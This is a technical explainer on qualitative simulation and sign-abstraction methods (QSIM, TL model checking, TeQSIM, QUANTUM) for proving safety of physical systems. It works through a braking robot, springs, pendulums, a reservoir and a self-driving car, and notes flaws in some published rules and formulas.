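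The hard part is expressing whole numbers in a language made for continuous quantities. The sine function helps because sin(πx) is zero only when x is a whole number. Say and Akın obtained π as twice the limit of arctan(x) as x goes to infinity, and built the sine by switching between operating regions, each with its own constraints. They also let several variables start anywhere between zero and infinity.

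Few robot models need to define π in this way, so a simpler language might seem to escape the result. Yılmaz and Say tested this idea with register machines, which are idealised computers with three instructions: add one to a register, set it to zero, and jump to another instruction if two registers are equal. A thesis on the same subject, *Computability-theoretic limitations of qualitative simulation*, shows that QSIM can simulate any register machine. No program can decide in general whether such a machine will halt, which again rules out a perfect simulator. Yılmaz and Say proved that the problem remains in two much smaller languages:

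- one that has only addition and constancy, but can switch between operating regions;
- one that has a single operating region, with addition, constancy, rates of change and multiplication.

A language weak enough to avoid the problem may be too weak to be useful. For example, Yılmaz and Say expect that a program that couldn't distinguish negative numbers from other numbers would report that everything is possible.

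Taşdemir and Say prove in *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won’t Go Away* that no single sound simulator can remove all false predictions, even if we exempt those that nobody can prove false.

These results do not affect soundness, which a safety proof depends on. They show only that some models produce false predictions, so the output for a particular model may still be exact. The predictions for the braking robot are exact, for example, because each of the three outcomes occurs in some real robot.

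Engineers can also keep improving the filters. A proof that a prediction is impossible can serve as the specification for a new filter, which is why Yılmaz and Say regard the early discoveries of false predictions as good news. One such discovery involved the equation A + Z = A, which forces Z to be zero. QSIM's addition filter accepts a positive Z if A is positive, because the sum of two positive numbers is positive.

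### Remove false branches with energy and derivatives

Adding conservation of energy to the spring's constraints leaves only the repeating cycle. The extra constraint follows from the original equations, but in 1986 Kuipers saw no clear way to derive it automatically for an arbitrary mechanism. By 2001, he could report filters that derive energy and work terms from some models and test the predictions against those terms.

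An energy filter doesn't help with the braking robot. Per unit of mass, the robot starts with energy v₀²/2, and the brake can absorb at most b × d₀ before contact. Both amounts are positive, but the model doesn't determine which is larger.

When a quantity is momentarily steady, the sign of its second derivative can often determine whether it will next rise, fall or stay where it is. If nothing determines this, the simulation can produce long sequences in which the quantity rises and falls without consequence. Kuipers calls such a part of the model a "chattering" region, and later versions of QSIM replace it with a single abstract state.

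The order of unrelated events also creates needless branches. If two robots brake in separate rooms, a simulation of both has to branch on which one stops first, even though neither affects the other. Later methods simulate the parts of a system separately and compare their timing only where they interact.

Without these measures, the number of branches can grow fast. Kuipers describes a chain of quantities in which each is the rate of change of the one before and all are positive and rising. Each quantity may or may not reach its next landmark, so ten of them can have 1,024 possible next states.

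### Add numbers where they are available

Partial numerical knowledge can rule out branches that signs alone leave open. Q2, an extension of QSIM, gives each landmark a numerical range and works out what the ranges imply along each predicted behaviour. If this leaves a landmark with no possible value, Q2 deletes that behaviour.

Kuipers gives the example of a water tank that drains faster as it fills. If the model specifies only the signs of the relationships, the water level can settle below the rim, settle exactly at the rim, or rise until the tank overflows. He then sets the capacity at 80 to 100 units and the inflow at 4 to 8, and bounds the outflow between two curves. With these limits, the level can only settle below the rim.

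The same method works on the braking robot. Suppose it starts at 2 metres per second, 3.5 metres from the obstacle, and brakes at a constant rate between 1 and 3 metres per second squared. Stopping takes at most 2 seconds, and the robot never travels faster than 2 metres per second, so it covers at most 4 metres. This crude bound exceeds 3.5 metres, so Q2 cannot rule out a collision.

Q3 tightens the bound by adding intermediate landmarks. Take v = 1 as one of them. Slowing from 2 to 1 takes at most a second at no more than 2 metres per second, and slowing from 1 to 0 takes at most another second at no more than 1 metre per second. The total is now at most 3 metres, which eliminates both collision outcomes. Dividing the speed range into more equal steps brings the bound closer to the true worst case:

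| Steps in the speed range | Bound on the stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m |
| 2 | 3 m |
| 4 | 2.5 m |
| 10 | 2.2 m |
| True worst case | 2 m |

Another technique calculates curves that enclose the quantity over time, which Kuipers calls dynamic envelopes. For this robot, the weakest brake gives the lower curve for distance, 3.5 − 2t + t²/2, which reaches its minimum of 1.5 metres after 2 seconds. For more complicated models, a program has to calculate the curves numerically, using a system of equations of twice the original order. The curves are usually close together at first but eventually spread apart, so Kuipers recommends combining them with Q2 and Q3.

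If the robot starts only 1.5 metres away, none of these techniques will or should reduce the outcomes to one, because only some of the brakes in the range stop it in time. The engineer has to measure the brake more precisely, slow the robot down or start braking earlier.

The deletions are also valid only if the ranges contain the true values. If a wet floor reduces braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and the collision that Q3 eliminated at 3.5 metres will happen. Probability distributions can also describe an uncertain floor, but they seldom produce the contradictions that justify deleting a behaviour, so they are better suited to ranking outcomes than to proving that one is impossible.

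### Model the objects that a robot handles

A robot that carries, pulls or stacks things needs a model of contact and containment as well as speed. Forbus's theory can express that someone can pull a block with an attached string if the string is taut, but cannot push the block with it. If the connection is an elastic band and the block is fixed in place, pulling stretches the band and may eventually break it.

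Such distinctions affect safety. Suppose the braking robot is towing a cart. With a rigid bar, the brake slows them both, but a rope goes slack as soon as the robot brakes, and the cart rolls into the back of the robot. We can find this hazard without numbers if the model includes the cart and describes a rope correctly.

Other qualitative models describe the spatial relations between objects. Apt and Brand, in *Infinite Qualitative Simulations by Means of Constraint Programming*, use a system of eight relations between two regions: disjoint, meeting, overlapping, equal, covering, containing, covered by, and inside. Two kinds of rule restrict how these relations combine and change:

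- **Combination.** If a ball is inside a cup and the cup is inside a box, the ball cannot be disjoint from the box. A table lists all 193 combinations that are possible for three regions.
- **Continuity.** Two regions cannot go from disjoint to overlapping without meeting first.

When a gripper lowers a ball into the hollow of a cup, the ball's region and the hollow are at first disjoint, then meet, then overlap, and finally the ball is inside. A plan that jumps from disjoint to inside breaks the continuity rule. The modeller can add other requirements in linear temporal logic, and the program then searches for an endless simulation that satisfies all of them or reports that there is none.

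Apt and Brand tried this on a navigation problem and a simulation of juggling. The program found solutions to both, although it needed a different search strategy for each. When they looked through solutions, they also found that some of their specifications were incomplete, so they added the missing formulas. Both models are symbolic, so the results don't show how well a physical robot would juggle.

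The ball and cup show how easily such a specification leaves something out. With only the rules above, the ball may leave through the side of the cup, because nothing distinguishes the wall from the opening. The modeller can fix this by making the wall a separate region that the ball may meet but never overlap. The ball may still stay in the cup when someone turns the cup upside down, because the model has no gravity. This extra behaviour is harmless in a safety proof, provided the model also allows the ball to fall. But a planner that looks for any sequence that works may choose one in which the robot carries the cup upside down.

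## Check a requirement against every qualitative behaviour

The braking robot's qualitative model has only three outcomes, so anyone can read through them and find the collision. Larger models can have dozens or hundreds of branches, some of which loop back on themselves, and checking them requires a program. In *Proving properties of continuous systems*, Shults and Kuipers (1997) connected QSIM to a model checker called TL. QSIM takes a qualitative differential equation, a set of constraints that represents every exact equation consistent with it, and produces a tree of possible behaviours. TL then checks whether a temporal logic formula is true of that tree.

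In TL, "necessarily" means "on all paths" and "possibly" means "on some path", so the query for the braking robot is

necessarily always (d = 0 → v = 0).

The tree has a separate state for the exact moment when d reaches zero, so the check cannot skip over the contact as the crude simulator did.

### From the tree to every exact equation

The method depends on the guaranteed coverage theorem. Under conditions described below, every solution of every exact equation that fits the qualitative model follows some path through the tree. Kuipers (1986) first proved this, and Shults and Kuipers restated it more precisely.

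A solution follows a path if we can give each landmark a number, and each event on the path a time, so that every state on the path correctly describes the solution. For example, the robot with a brake of 2 that starts 1.5 metres away at 2 metres per second follows the branch that stops short. Every state on that branch is correct when d₀ is 1.5, v₀ is 2, the landmark where the robot stops is 0.5, and the two events happen at 0 and 1 second.

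Shults and Kuipers's main theorem is that if a universal property is true of the whole tree, it is true of every solution of every exact equation that fits the model. Each solution follows some path in the tree, and the property holds on all paths, so it holds on that one. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that a formula true of a path is also true of the motion that the path describes.

A formula is universal if it contains no "possibly" after being rewritten so that every "not" stands directly in front of a basic proposition. The rewriting is necessary because "not necessarily p" means "possibly not p".

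*Reasoning in Logic about Continuous Systems*, an earlier version of the work by Kuipers and Shults, gives the example that whatever goes up in a constant gravitational field must come down. A successful check on the tree confirms this for every launch speed, whereas a simulation could confirm it for only one at a time.

### What the theorem requires of the tree

The tree has to be closed, meaning that every path ends in a state of rest, a repetition of an earlier state, or a boundary where the model stops applying. If QSIM runs out of memory first, the unexplored part of the tree may contain a real behaviour.

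Some trees never close. For example, QSIM normally adds a new landmark at each peak of a damped spring's swing, and the peaks keep shrinking forever. Users can instead forbid new landmarks and let QSIM treat two states as a repetition whenever their descriptions match, even if their exact values differ. Every model then has a finite closed tree, but users can no longer add numerical ranges, because QSIM stores these separately for each branch and loose matching mixes the branches.

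The braking tree is closed because each of its three paths ends where v or d reaches zero. Shults and Kuipers treat such a boundary as the end of the behaviour, so the standing mode needs a separate argument. In that mode, d and v no longer change, so whatever the formula required at the moment of stopping remains true.

The basic propositions must also be determined, meaning that QSIM has enough information to settle them in every state where the formula uses them. The exceptions in the basic language concern infinite time. Suppose a quantity x grows at a rate that rises with x. If x′ = x, it becomes infinite only after infinite time, but if x′ = x², it does so in finite time. The qualitative model covers both equations, so it can't settle whether the time is finite or infinite. TL warns the user when a query depends on such a state.

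In TL, "eventually" includes states that a system approaches forever but never reaches, so a robot whose braking force is proportional to its speed satisfies "eventually (v = 0)" without ever stopping. An engineer can exclude this case by writing "eventually (v = 0 and time is finite)", but this still doesn't limit how long the robot can take to stop.

Finally, the theorem covers only solutions that change smoothly and don't reverse direction infinitely often within a finite time.

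### What "possibly" and a failed check can prove

A true "possibly" formula does not by itself prove that a real system can behave as the formula describes, because the path that makes it true may be spurious. For example, QSIM's tree for the frictionless spring includes a path on which the swings grow. This makes "Possibly, a later swing is larger than the first" true of the tree, even though no frictionless spring behaves that way.

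The inference is valid if the tree is complete, meaning that every path describes a solution of at least one exact equation that fits the model. The user has to establish this separately, by a mathematical proof or by finding a numerical solution for each path. The three-outcome braking tree is complete because the robots that started 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres away each produce a different outcome. So "possibly, eventually (v = 0 and d > 0)" is true of some robot with this qualitative model, though not of the one that started 0.5 metres from the wall.

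A failed check has the same weakness. The braking requirement fails on the three-outcome tree because on one path d reaches zero while v is positive. Such a path can be spurious, and although this one is genuine, it may belong to a robot with a weaker brake or a shorter distance than the one being checked. The opposite claim, "necessarily, eventually (d = 0 and v > 0)", fails on the same tree, so the two checks prove neither that the robot is safe nor that it will crash. To prove that it will crash, an engineer needs the opposite claim to pass.

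TL can also print the path that violates the requirement, which helps with debugging. If the tree contains a sequence of events that the user knows is physically impossible, that sequence shows where the model needs another constraint.

### Springs and billiard balls

Shults and Kuipers tested the method on two springs, without allowing QSIM to add landmarks. They gave the undamped spring one fixed landmark, X*, to the right of the centre, and QSIM predicted three behaviours: the mass stops short of X*, just reaches it, or passes it. The damped spring's tree also has three branches. In one the mass keeps oscillating, and in the other two it settles at the centre, from the left or from the right.

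| Property | Undamped, all paths | Damped, all paths | Damped, some path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mass never comes to rest | True | False | True |
| The behaviour reaches a repeating cycle | True | False | True |
| The mass crosses the centre infinitely often in each direction | True | False | True |

The results for the undamped spring hold for any spring whose restoring force grows with displacement. Each result in the last column holds for at least one damped spring, because that tree is complete. On some paths, the mass swings several times and then creeps to the centre without crossing it again. This can happen, but only if the spring or the friction is nonlinear.

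The undamped tree is not complete, because its loosely matched cycles allow the mass to stop short of X* on one swing and pass it on the next, which conservation of energy forbids. So if X* marked the edge of a shelf, the requirement "a mass that misses the shelf on its first swing always misses it" would fail the check, although every undamped spring satisfies it. Removing X* leaves a single genuine behaviour, but the requirement can't be expressed without that landmark. Matching cycles more strictly solves the problem here and keeps X*.

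Their billiard example shows how much numbers can narrow the predictions. Three balls, A, B and C, roll at constant velocities on paths that may cross. Without numbers, QSIM predicts 55 behaviours, representing the different orders in which the balls can collide, pass one another or roll away. If A and B move at 2 units per second and C at some constant speed between 1.5 and 3.5, only three remain: C passes ahead of B, passes behind it or hits it. If C also moves at 2 units per second, the only remaining behaviour is that it hits B after half a second.

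On the three-branch tree, TL established that B and C can collide, that any such collision happens at 0.5 seconds, and that A and C never collide. The last result depends on the order of events, since B blocks C in the one case where C might have reached A. The collision between B and C is very unlikely because it requires C's speed to be exactly 2, but a "possibly" result does not show how unlikely a collision is.

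### Prove that the braking robot stops

Suppose measurements show that the braking robot starts at a speed between 1.8 and 2.0 metres per second, that its brake delivers a constant value between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second squared, and that the obstacle is 2.5 metres away. The stopping distance is v₀²/2b, so its extremes are

1.8² / (2 × 1.2) = 1.35 metres and 2.0² / (2 × 1.0) = 2.0 metres.

The robot therefore stops between 0.5 and 1.15 metres from the obstacle. This rules out both branches that end in contact, leaving only the path where the robot stops short. The requirement is then true of the whole tree, so by the main theorem it holds for every robot within these ranges.

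A program that has the ranges but not the formula v₀²/2b can reach the same conclusion by Q3's method, but it must divide the speed range into at least five steps. Four steps give an upper bound of 2.5 metres on the stopping distance, which leaves no margin, and five lower the bound to 2.4 metres.

The requirement now passes because d never reaches zero, so the left-hand side of the implication is always false. Earlier this was a sign of a faulty check, but here it is the result we wanted. The engineer can confirm that d stays positive with the stronger query "necessarily always (d > 0)". The query "possibly, eventually (v = 0)" is also worth checking because it is false if contradictory ranges have left the tree without any paths.

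The same ranges give different answers at other distances:

| Distance at which braking starts | Remaining outcomes | What the checks prove |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | Stops short | Every robot in the ranges is safe |
| 1.9 m | All three | Neither safety nor a certain collision |
| 1.3 m | Hits while moving | Every robot in the ranges crashes |

### Controllers that combine several laws

The braking robot follows a single rule, but practical controllers often need different rules for different conditions. Kuipers and Åström (1994), in *The Composition and Validation of Heterogeneous Control Laws*, used qualitative simulation and temporal logic to verify two such controllers, which they call heterogeneous. The designer divides the operating conditions into overlapping regions and writes a simple control law for each. The controller's output is a weighted average of the laws' outputs. The weights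 always add up to 1 and shift gradually from one law to the next.

Their simpler example keeps the water in a tank near a target level. When the level is low, the drain stays shut, and when it is high, the drain is fully open. In the normal region, the drain opens further as the level rises. If q is the inflow, u the drain opening and p(x) the effect of the water level x on the outflow, the level changes at the rate

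x′ = q − u × p(x).

Simulating each law separately gave 3 behaviours for the low law, 34 for the normal and 21 for the high. The checker confirmed that the level always rises when it is below the central part of the normal region and always falls when it is above it, and that the normal law brings the level to a stable equilibrium within that part.

The laws still have to work together where their regions overlap. With weights w₁ and w₂, the rate of change there is

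x′ = w₁(q − u₁p(x)) + w₂(q − u₂p(x)).

If both brackets are positive, their weighted average is also positive, and if both are negative, it is negative. The level therefore moves in the right direction whatever the shape of the weights, so the designer can choose that shape for other reasons.

This guarantee holds only if the inflow lies between the two values at which the normal law would hold the level steady at the edges of its central part, and if a fully open drain can release more than the inflow at the upper edge. Failed checks revealed that the model needed such conditions, but Kuipers and Åström worked them out themselves. They also combined the results for the separate laws by hand into a guarantee for the whole controller. In one set of numerical simulations, they sometimes let the inflow drop to zero, which is outside the proven range and would leave an empty tank empty.

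Their other example is a chemical reactor in which heating increases the yield at low temperatures and reduces it at high ones. A controller that always responded to a low yield with more heat would lower the yield further at high temperatures. Their controller responds to a low yield by heating below the peak and cooling above it. It does nothing in a narrow zone around the peak, where changing the temperature has almost no effect.

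They proved that after the concentration of the incoming reactant rises or falls, the reactor always reaches a stable state, either at the target yield or in the zone around the peak. They could not guarantee the target yield itself, because with too little reactant no temperature can produce it. QSIM predicted 9 behaviours after a rise and 23 after a fall, and the property held for all of them. To get trees that small, they had to search for a suitable level of abstraction and assume that the reaction always stays near equilibrium, so the proof does not cover a reactor that is far from it.

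They also ran QSIM on a simple feedback controller, and it left some of the 17 predicted behaviours unfinished. Every resting state in the tree had zero error, but because the tree wasn't closed, this check alone is not a proof under the conditions Shults and Kuipers later set out.

### Steer the simulation with a formula

TL checks a tree that QSIM has already built, and a large model may produce far more branches than needed. Brajnik and Clancy (1996) introduced TeQSIM in *Trajectory Constraints in Qualitative Simulation*. It takes temporal formulas as input and drops a branch as soon as it can no longer satisfy them. Clancy and Kuipers (1998) present this as a generalisation of what QSIM already does, since QSIM's continuity rules also constrain which states can follow which.

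The formulas can describe events outside the model, such as a forecast change in an inflow or somebody opening a valve. They can also describe the failure the engineer is worried about. For the braking robot, the engineer would enter "eventually (d = 0 and v > 0)", and TeQSIM would keep only the behaviours that include a collision. If none remained, the robot would be safe under the model's assumptions.

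In *Control of Hybrid Systems using Qualitative Simulation*, Brajnik and Clancy applied this approach to a model of Lake Travis, a reservoir near Austin, Texas. The forecast was for a sudden increase in inflow. The operator had to keep the lake from overflowing or falling too low, without releasing more water than the farms downstream could take.

1. With no action, TeQSIM predicted three behaviours, and the lake overflowed in two of them.
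2. The user proposed opening the floodgate once, and then restricted the simulation to behaviours that still ended in an overflow.
3. If the gate opened by at least 3 feet, the lake could overflow only when the opening came later than 11.2 days after the start. Opening it earlier therefore prevents the overflow.
4. An opening of 6 feet could release too much water downstream, so the final plan was to open the gate by 3, 4 or 5 feet within 11.2 days.

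The third step is a proof by contraposition. It gives the operator a deadline, which is more useful than a verdict on one proposed plan. The example used quantitative data on the real lake, but the result depends on the forecast and the model's numerical bounds. A formula that describes the inflow serves as an assumption about the environment. TeQSIM removes the behaviours that contradict this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply if one of them happens.

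Brajnik and Clancy could check a given plan automatically, but a person had to propose the action and supply starting values for its size. They had not yet implemented a program to generate plans. They also found that uncertainty builds up quickly over a sequence of actions, so that unlikely or spurious behaviours can prevent the checking program from approving a reasonable plan.

### Later work

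Other researchers applied TL to models of chemical reaction controllers, but building the models remained hard. *Model Revision* (Clancy, Brajnik and Kay, 1997) lists this difficulty as one reason qualitative simulation was not more widely used. Analysing the predictions and revising the model took considerable expertise, and users had to do much of that work themselves.

By 2002 the qualitative models had become useful even without the simulator. Kuipers and Ramamoorthy (2002), in *Qualitative Modeling and Heterogeneous Control of Global System Behavior*, designed a controller that swings a hanging pendulum up and balances it upright, a task related to keeping a walking robot on its feet. The controller has three laws:

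- **Balance.** Near the top, it pushes the pendulum back harder than gravity pulls it over. The pendulum then behaves like a damped spring and settles upright.
- **Pump.** When the pendulum has too little energy to reach the top, the controller pushes in the direction of motion and adds more energy than friction removes.
- **Spin.** When the pendulum has too much energy, the controller slows it down.

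The boundary between pumping and spinning is the energy of a pendulum that stands motionless at the top. One law raises the energy towards this value from below and the other lowers it from above, so the pendulum approaches the boundary and follows it into the region where the balancing law takes over. Even strong pumping cannot make it overshoot. The proof requires only qualitative conditions, such as a pumping force that exceeds friction at every speed, so an engineer can choose any forces that meet them.

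Kuipers and Ramamoorthy proved the results they needed about springs by hand. They note that QSIM and a model checker could have generated such proofs, and they expect that option to matter for more complex models. But they caution that qualitative simulation is no "magic bullet" for arbitrary nonlinear systems. In the pendulum example, the rest of the proof became simple only after the designers had used their knowledge of pendulums to choose the three regions and the energy boundary.

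## Turn the robot's equations into a finite model by tracking signs

QSIM suits a robot whose exact equations are unknown. An engineer who has the equations can instead build a finite model from them by sign abstraction, which records only whether chosen functions of the robot's state are positive, zero or negative. Ashish Tiwari and Gaurav Khanna developed this method for hybrid systems, and Tiwari's tool HybridSAL automates it for equations that contain only polynomials. Denman's tool QUANTUM extends it to equations with sines, exponentials and square roots. The equations for a robot that steers include at least sines, because its sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading.

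### Divide the states into cells

The engineer chooses some functions of the state, and each combination of their signs becomes one cell of the finite model. A cell stands for every exact state in which the functions have those signs. For the braking robot, the obvious functions are d and v. Neither goes below zero in this model, so there are four cells: the robot is moving with room ahead, stopped with room ahead, stopped touching the obstacle, or hitting the obstacle while moving.

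With k functions there are 3ᵏ combinations of signs, but many contain no states. For example, if the functions include d − 1 and d − 2, no distance d makes the first negative and the second positive. The tool uses a theorem prover to look for such contradictions and deletes the cells where the prover finds one.

The starting conditions have to fit the cells too. If the robot never starts faster than 2 metres per second, the engineer can add the function v − 2. Without it, the starting cell also contains faster starting speeds, and the proof has to cover them.

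### Find the moves between cells

The Lie derivative of a function is the rate at which it changes as the system moves. To calculate it, we multiply the function's slope in each variable by that variable's own rate of change and add up the results. For a function g of distance and speed, this gives

g′ = (∂g/∂d) × (−v) + (∂g/∂v) × (−b).

The rate of d is therefore −v, the rate of v is −b, and the rate of v² is −2bv. The method doesn't require solving the differential equations, which is a large part of its appeal, since most nonlinear ones have no closed-form solution.

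For each cell, the tool asks the prover about the sign of each function's rate, and the answers determine which signs the function can have next:

| Sign of g now | What the prover establishes throughout the cell | Possible next signs |
|---|---|---|
| + | g′ ≥ 0 | + |
| + | Nothing | + or 0 |
| − | g′ ≤ 0 | − |
| − | Nothing | − or 0 |
| 0 | g′ > 0 | + |
| 0 | g′ < 0 | − |
| 0 | g′ = 0, and g has a nonzero slope in some direction | 0 |
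| 0 | Nothing | +, 0 or − |

The braking robot starts in the cell where d and v are both positive. Both are falling, so each may stay positive or reach zero. The robot can therefore remain in its cell or end in any of the three outcomes that QSIM found, and a model checker will report the crash.

Hybrid systems can also jump, as when a ball bounces and its velocity changes instantly. The tool computes each function's value after the jump and uses the prover to find its sign. When the braking robot switches to standing, d and v don't change, and every rate is zero in the standing mode.

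### Add the function that removes the crash

The signs of d and v can't show whether the robot has room to stop, so the model needs a function that does. Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the obstacle gives

f = d − v²/(2b).

Its Lie derivative is

f′ = 1 × (−v) + (−v/b) × (−b) = −v + v = 0.

While the robot brakes, the distance it needs to stop shrinks as fast as the distance it has left. So f stays positive if it starts positive, as it does for the robot that starts 1.5 metres away at 2 metres per second with a braking rate of 2. A crash requires d = 0 and v > 0, which would make f negative. No state combines these signs with a positive f, so the tool deletes that cell, which removes the crash from the model.

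Twelve combinations of signs are possible for d, v and f when d and v can't be negative, and six of them contain states. They form three separate pairs:

| Sign of f at the start | The only way out of the starting cell |
|---|---|
| + | Stops short of the obstacle |
| 0 | Touches it at zero speed |
| − | Hits it while moving |

The condition f > 0 is an invariant, meaning that once true, it stays true along every trajectory of the model. Multiplying it by b gives bd > v²/2, the comparison of energies that the purely qualitative model could not decide.

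Real brakes vary, but f needs only a small change to allow for that. Let m be the weakest braking the engineer is willing to vouch for, and use f = d − v²/(2m). If the actual braking at some moment is b, then

f′ = v × (b/m − 1),

which is never negative as long as b is at least m. The table of rules then keeps a positive f positive, even if the brake's strength changes during the stop. With m = 1 and a start at 2 metres per second, f is 0.5 from 2.5 metres away, so the robot is safe. From 1.9 metres f is −0.1, and the method proves nothing. On a wet floor where b is only 0.5, f′ is negative and the crash comes back into the model.

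The same model can't be used to prove that the robot ever stops. It allows the robot to stay in the starting cell forever, so "eventually (v = 0)" fails. That property needs a separate argument. Speed falls by at least m every second, so the robot stops within v₀/m seconds.

### Why the proof carries over, and where it can fail

When a real trajectory leaves a cell, some function changes sign. The functions are smooth, so none can go from positive to negative without passing through zero. If a function goes from positive to zero, its rate must have been negative somewhere in the cell. The prover therefore can't have proved that the rate is never negative there, so the model still includes the move to zero. A similar argument covers most of the other rules. If it covers all of them, every real trajectory has a matching path in the model, and universal properties proved of the model also hold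 for the original system, as they do with a QSIM tree.

If the prover runs out of time on a proof, the tool keeps the cell or move in question, so the model gains spurious behaviours but loses no real ones. An engineer can also try a badly chosen function without invalidating the result.

One of the rules is wrong in some cases, however. In 2016, Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A method for invariant generation for polynomial continuous systems*, gave a counterexample to Tiwari's treatment of functions that are zero and have a zero rate. A point moves steadily to the right, so x′ = 1 and y′ = 0, and the chosen functions are

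p = y + x² and q = y − x².

The point leaves the origin at once, making p positive and q negative. But both functions are zero at the origin, and so are their rates, 2x and −2x, so under the rule both stay at zero and the point never leaves. If an unsafe region lay to the right, the finite model would wrongly show the system to be safe.

The extra nonzero-slope condition in Denman's version of the rule prevents the error in simpler cases, such as x² on its own, but not in this one, because p and q both have a slope of 1 in the y direction. His claim that the method is sound therefore has an exception. Engineers can avoid the problem by allowing all three signs whenever a function and its rate are both zero, unless the rate is zero everywhere, as it is for f when the brake is constant. This adds some more spurious moves to the model.

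Sogokon and colleagues fixed the problem more thoroughly. For every pair of neighbouring cells, their algorithm decides whether any trajectory can pass from one to the other without leaving the two, and it deletes the move only if none can. This also removes impossible moves that Tiwari's rules keep. In one example, trajectories circle around a resting point at the origin. Tiwari's rules allow a trajectory to reach the origin from elsewhere, while the exact algorithm correctly rules this out. In the worst case, though, ten functions produce 59,049 cells and about 282 million moves to check.

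If d and v are the only functions, even an exact model in this sense contains the braking robot's crash, because each move out of the starting cell is made by at least one robot.

### Energy as a source of functions

Denman suggests starting with the functions that appear in the problem itself, such as the state variables, the conditions for switching modes and the limits in the requirement. After that, one can add the functions' rates of change, then the rates of those rates, and so on. He tested this recipe on a pendulum with friction,

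θ′ = ω and ω′ = −sin θ − ω,

where θ is the angle from hanging straight down and ω the speed of rotation. Someone releases the pendulum from rest at an angle of 1 radian, and the requirement is that the angle never exceeds 2. QUANTUM first used MetiTarski, limited to one second per question, to build the whole finite model. It then passed the model to the model checker NuSMV.

| Functions | Combinations of signs | Time to build the model |
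|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 83 s |
| 5 | 243 | 187 s |
| 6 | 729 | 633 s |
| 7 | 2,187 | 2,096 s |
| 8 | 6,561 | 8,460 s |

The time roughly tripled with each extra function, and none of the five models was good enough to prove the requirement. When Denman added one energy-like function to the first set, QUANTUM proved it in 52 seconds.

We can see why by doing the calculation by hand. Up to a constant factor, the pendulum's energy is

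E = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ,

and its rate works out as −ω², so friction can only reduce it. The pendulum starts with an energy of about 0.46, and it would need at least 1.42 to reach an angle of 2. One of the functions that Denman lists is 4.2214 + 4.2214ω² − 8.4428 cos θ, which is just 8.4428 × (E − ½). Its sign records whether the energy is above or below a half, and this one fact settles the matter.

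E is a Lyapunov function, meaning it is zero at a resting point, positive around it, and never rises as the system moves. Engineers have long used such functions to prove that systems are stable. Here, trajectories can cross the boundary E = ½ only inwards.

Nearly all the running time went into proving inequalities, while NuSMV usually needed less than a second. MetiTarski replaces sines and similar functions with polynomial bounds, and the running time of the procedures that settle polynomial inequalities can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If the time for n variables grew like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, going from three variables to five would multiply it by about 17 million. MetiTarski also can't detect that a statement is false, so it searches for a proof until it reaches its time limit. For one of the pendulum models, raising the limit to 20 seconds per question produced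 nine more proofs. Raising it from four minutes to ten produced only four more, and that run took almost three hours.

### Check the energy of a bouncing ball

In another of Denman's experiments, a ball falls from rest inside a trough of a sine curve and bounces off the curve, losing some energy each time. The ball must never rise above height 1, the level of the crests. QUANTUM first used seven functions taken from the problem, built 77 cells and failed after 107 seconds. Denman then removed three of the functions and added one meant to limit the ball's energy. With these, QUANTUM built 30 cells and reported a proof in 27 seconds.

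The formula he gives for this energy is not the usual one. For a ball with a mass of 1 kilogram, height h and velocity components vₓ and v_y, the energy should be

E = ½(vₓ² + v_y²) + 9.8h.

The printed version takes the square root of vₓ² + v_y², and it measures height from the curve below the ball instead of from a fixed level. In the list of functions for the successful run, the energy term omits the ball's height. The proof can't work with that list because the sign of the printed function doesn't limit how high a ball can be, so the rules have to let a ball rising just below height 1 continue past it.

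With the correct formula, the idea is good. A ball at rest below height 1 has an energy of less than 9.8. Gravity leaves this total unchanged, and bounces and air resistance reduce it. At height 1 the ball would have an energy of at least 9.8, so it never gets there. But the printed equation of motion, v_y′ = −9.8 + 0.01v_y², also needs a correction, because in it the air pushes the ball upwards even while it is rising, which adds energy.

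QUANTUM may have used different formulas from the printed ones. Denman (2014), in *QUANTUM*, released the code and several benchmark problems, where readers could look for the formulas. Until someone reruns the case, the 27 seconds are evidence that the tool reported success, but not that the ball in the printed model stays in its trough.

### Refine the model after a false alarm

When a model checker reports a path to an unsafe cell, the engineer has to find out whether the original system can follow it. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this check. The program tests the path against the original equations, and if the system cannot follow it, the program adds just enough detail to the finite model to rule the path out and searches again.

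QUANTUM contains a limited version of this. It builds cells outward from the starting cell and stops as soon as it reaches an unsafe one. It then gives MetiTarski more time to rule out the last move, or rewrites the sines and cosines as polynomials. If that fails, it tries to prove that the cell before the unsafe one contains no states. It stops after a set number of attempts. Denman left the search for new functions to future work.

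Stopping early is useful mainly because it shortens proof attempts that fail. For the pendulum with eight functions, it cut the time of a failed attempt from 8,460 seconds to 320. Across the pendulum models for which the requirement was proved, early stopping, refinement and parallel processing made QUANTUM about 2.8 times as fast on average.

Refinement can fail when the mistake lies further back, as it did in a model of two connected water tanks. The requirement is that the water levels, starting from a given range, avoid a small region of unsafe combinations. With a limit of a tenth of a second per question, QUANTUM reported a violation. Refinement removed several impossible cells and then got stuck on a move that MetiTarski could not rule out in 1,000 seconds. The move was correct under the rules, and the fault was a spurious cell several steps earlier, which QUANTUM's refinement did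 not check. When Denman raised the limit to one second for all questions, QUANTUM proved the requirement in 41 seconds with 14 cells and the same functions as before.

More time did not help with a self-driving car. The car drives at a speed of 2 on a straight road whose edges are 1 unit from its centre, with a canal 2 units from the centre on each side. It starts with a heading of at most 45 degrees to either side. When it reaches an edge, it steers back at π/4 radians per second.

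1. With eight functions taken from the problem, QUANTUM built 142 cells, ten of which were unsafe.
2. With three rates of change added, it built 52 cells, and three were unsafe. Refinement could not remove any of them.
3. Denman used the exact solution of the equations for each remaining case, and MetiTarski proved that the car's position never reaches the canal. The whole run took 105 seconds.

The geometry supports this result. The car turns on a circle with a radius of 8/π, or about 2.55 units. If it crosses the edge at 45 degrees, it goes about 0.75 units past the edge before it comes back, which is short of the canal at 1 unit past the edge.

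Denman attributes the failure of the first two attempts to the loss of time, since the cells don't record how long the car has been turning. For the turn itself, though, there is a function that would have worked without a clock. If p is the car's position across the road, negative on the right, and γ is its heading, positive to the right, then during a turn away from the right-hand canal

C = p + (8/π) cos γ

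stays constant. It is the position of the centre of the turning circle, which doesn't move. When the car crosses the right edge, C is at least 0.80, and at the canal it could be at most 0.55. The sign of C − 0.7 would therefore exclude the canal, just as the sign of f excludes the crash of the braking robot.

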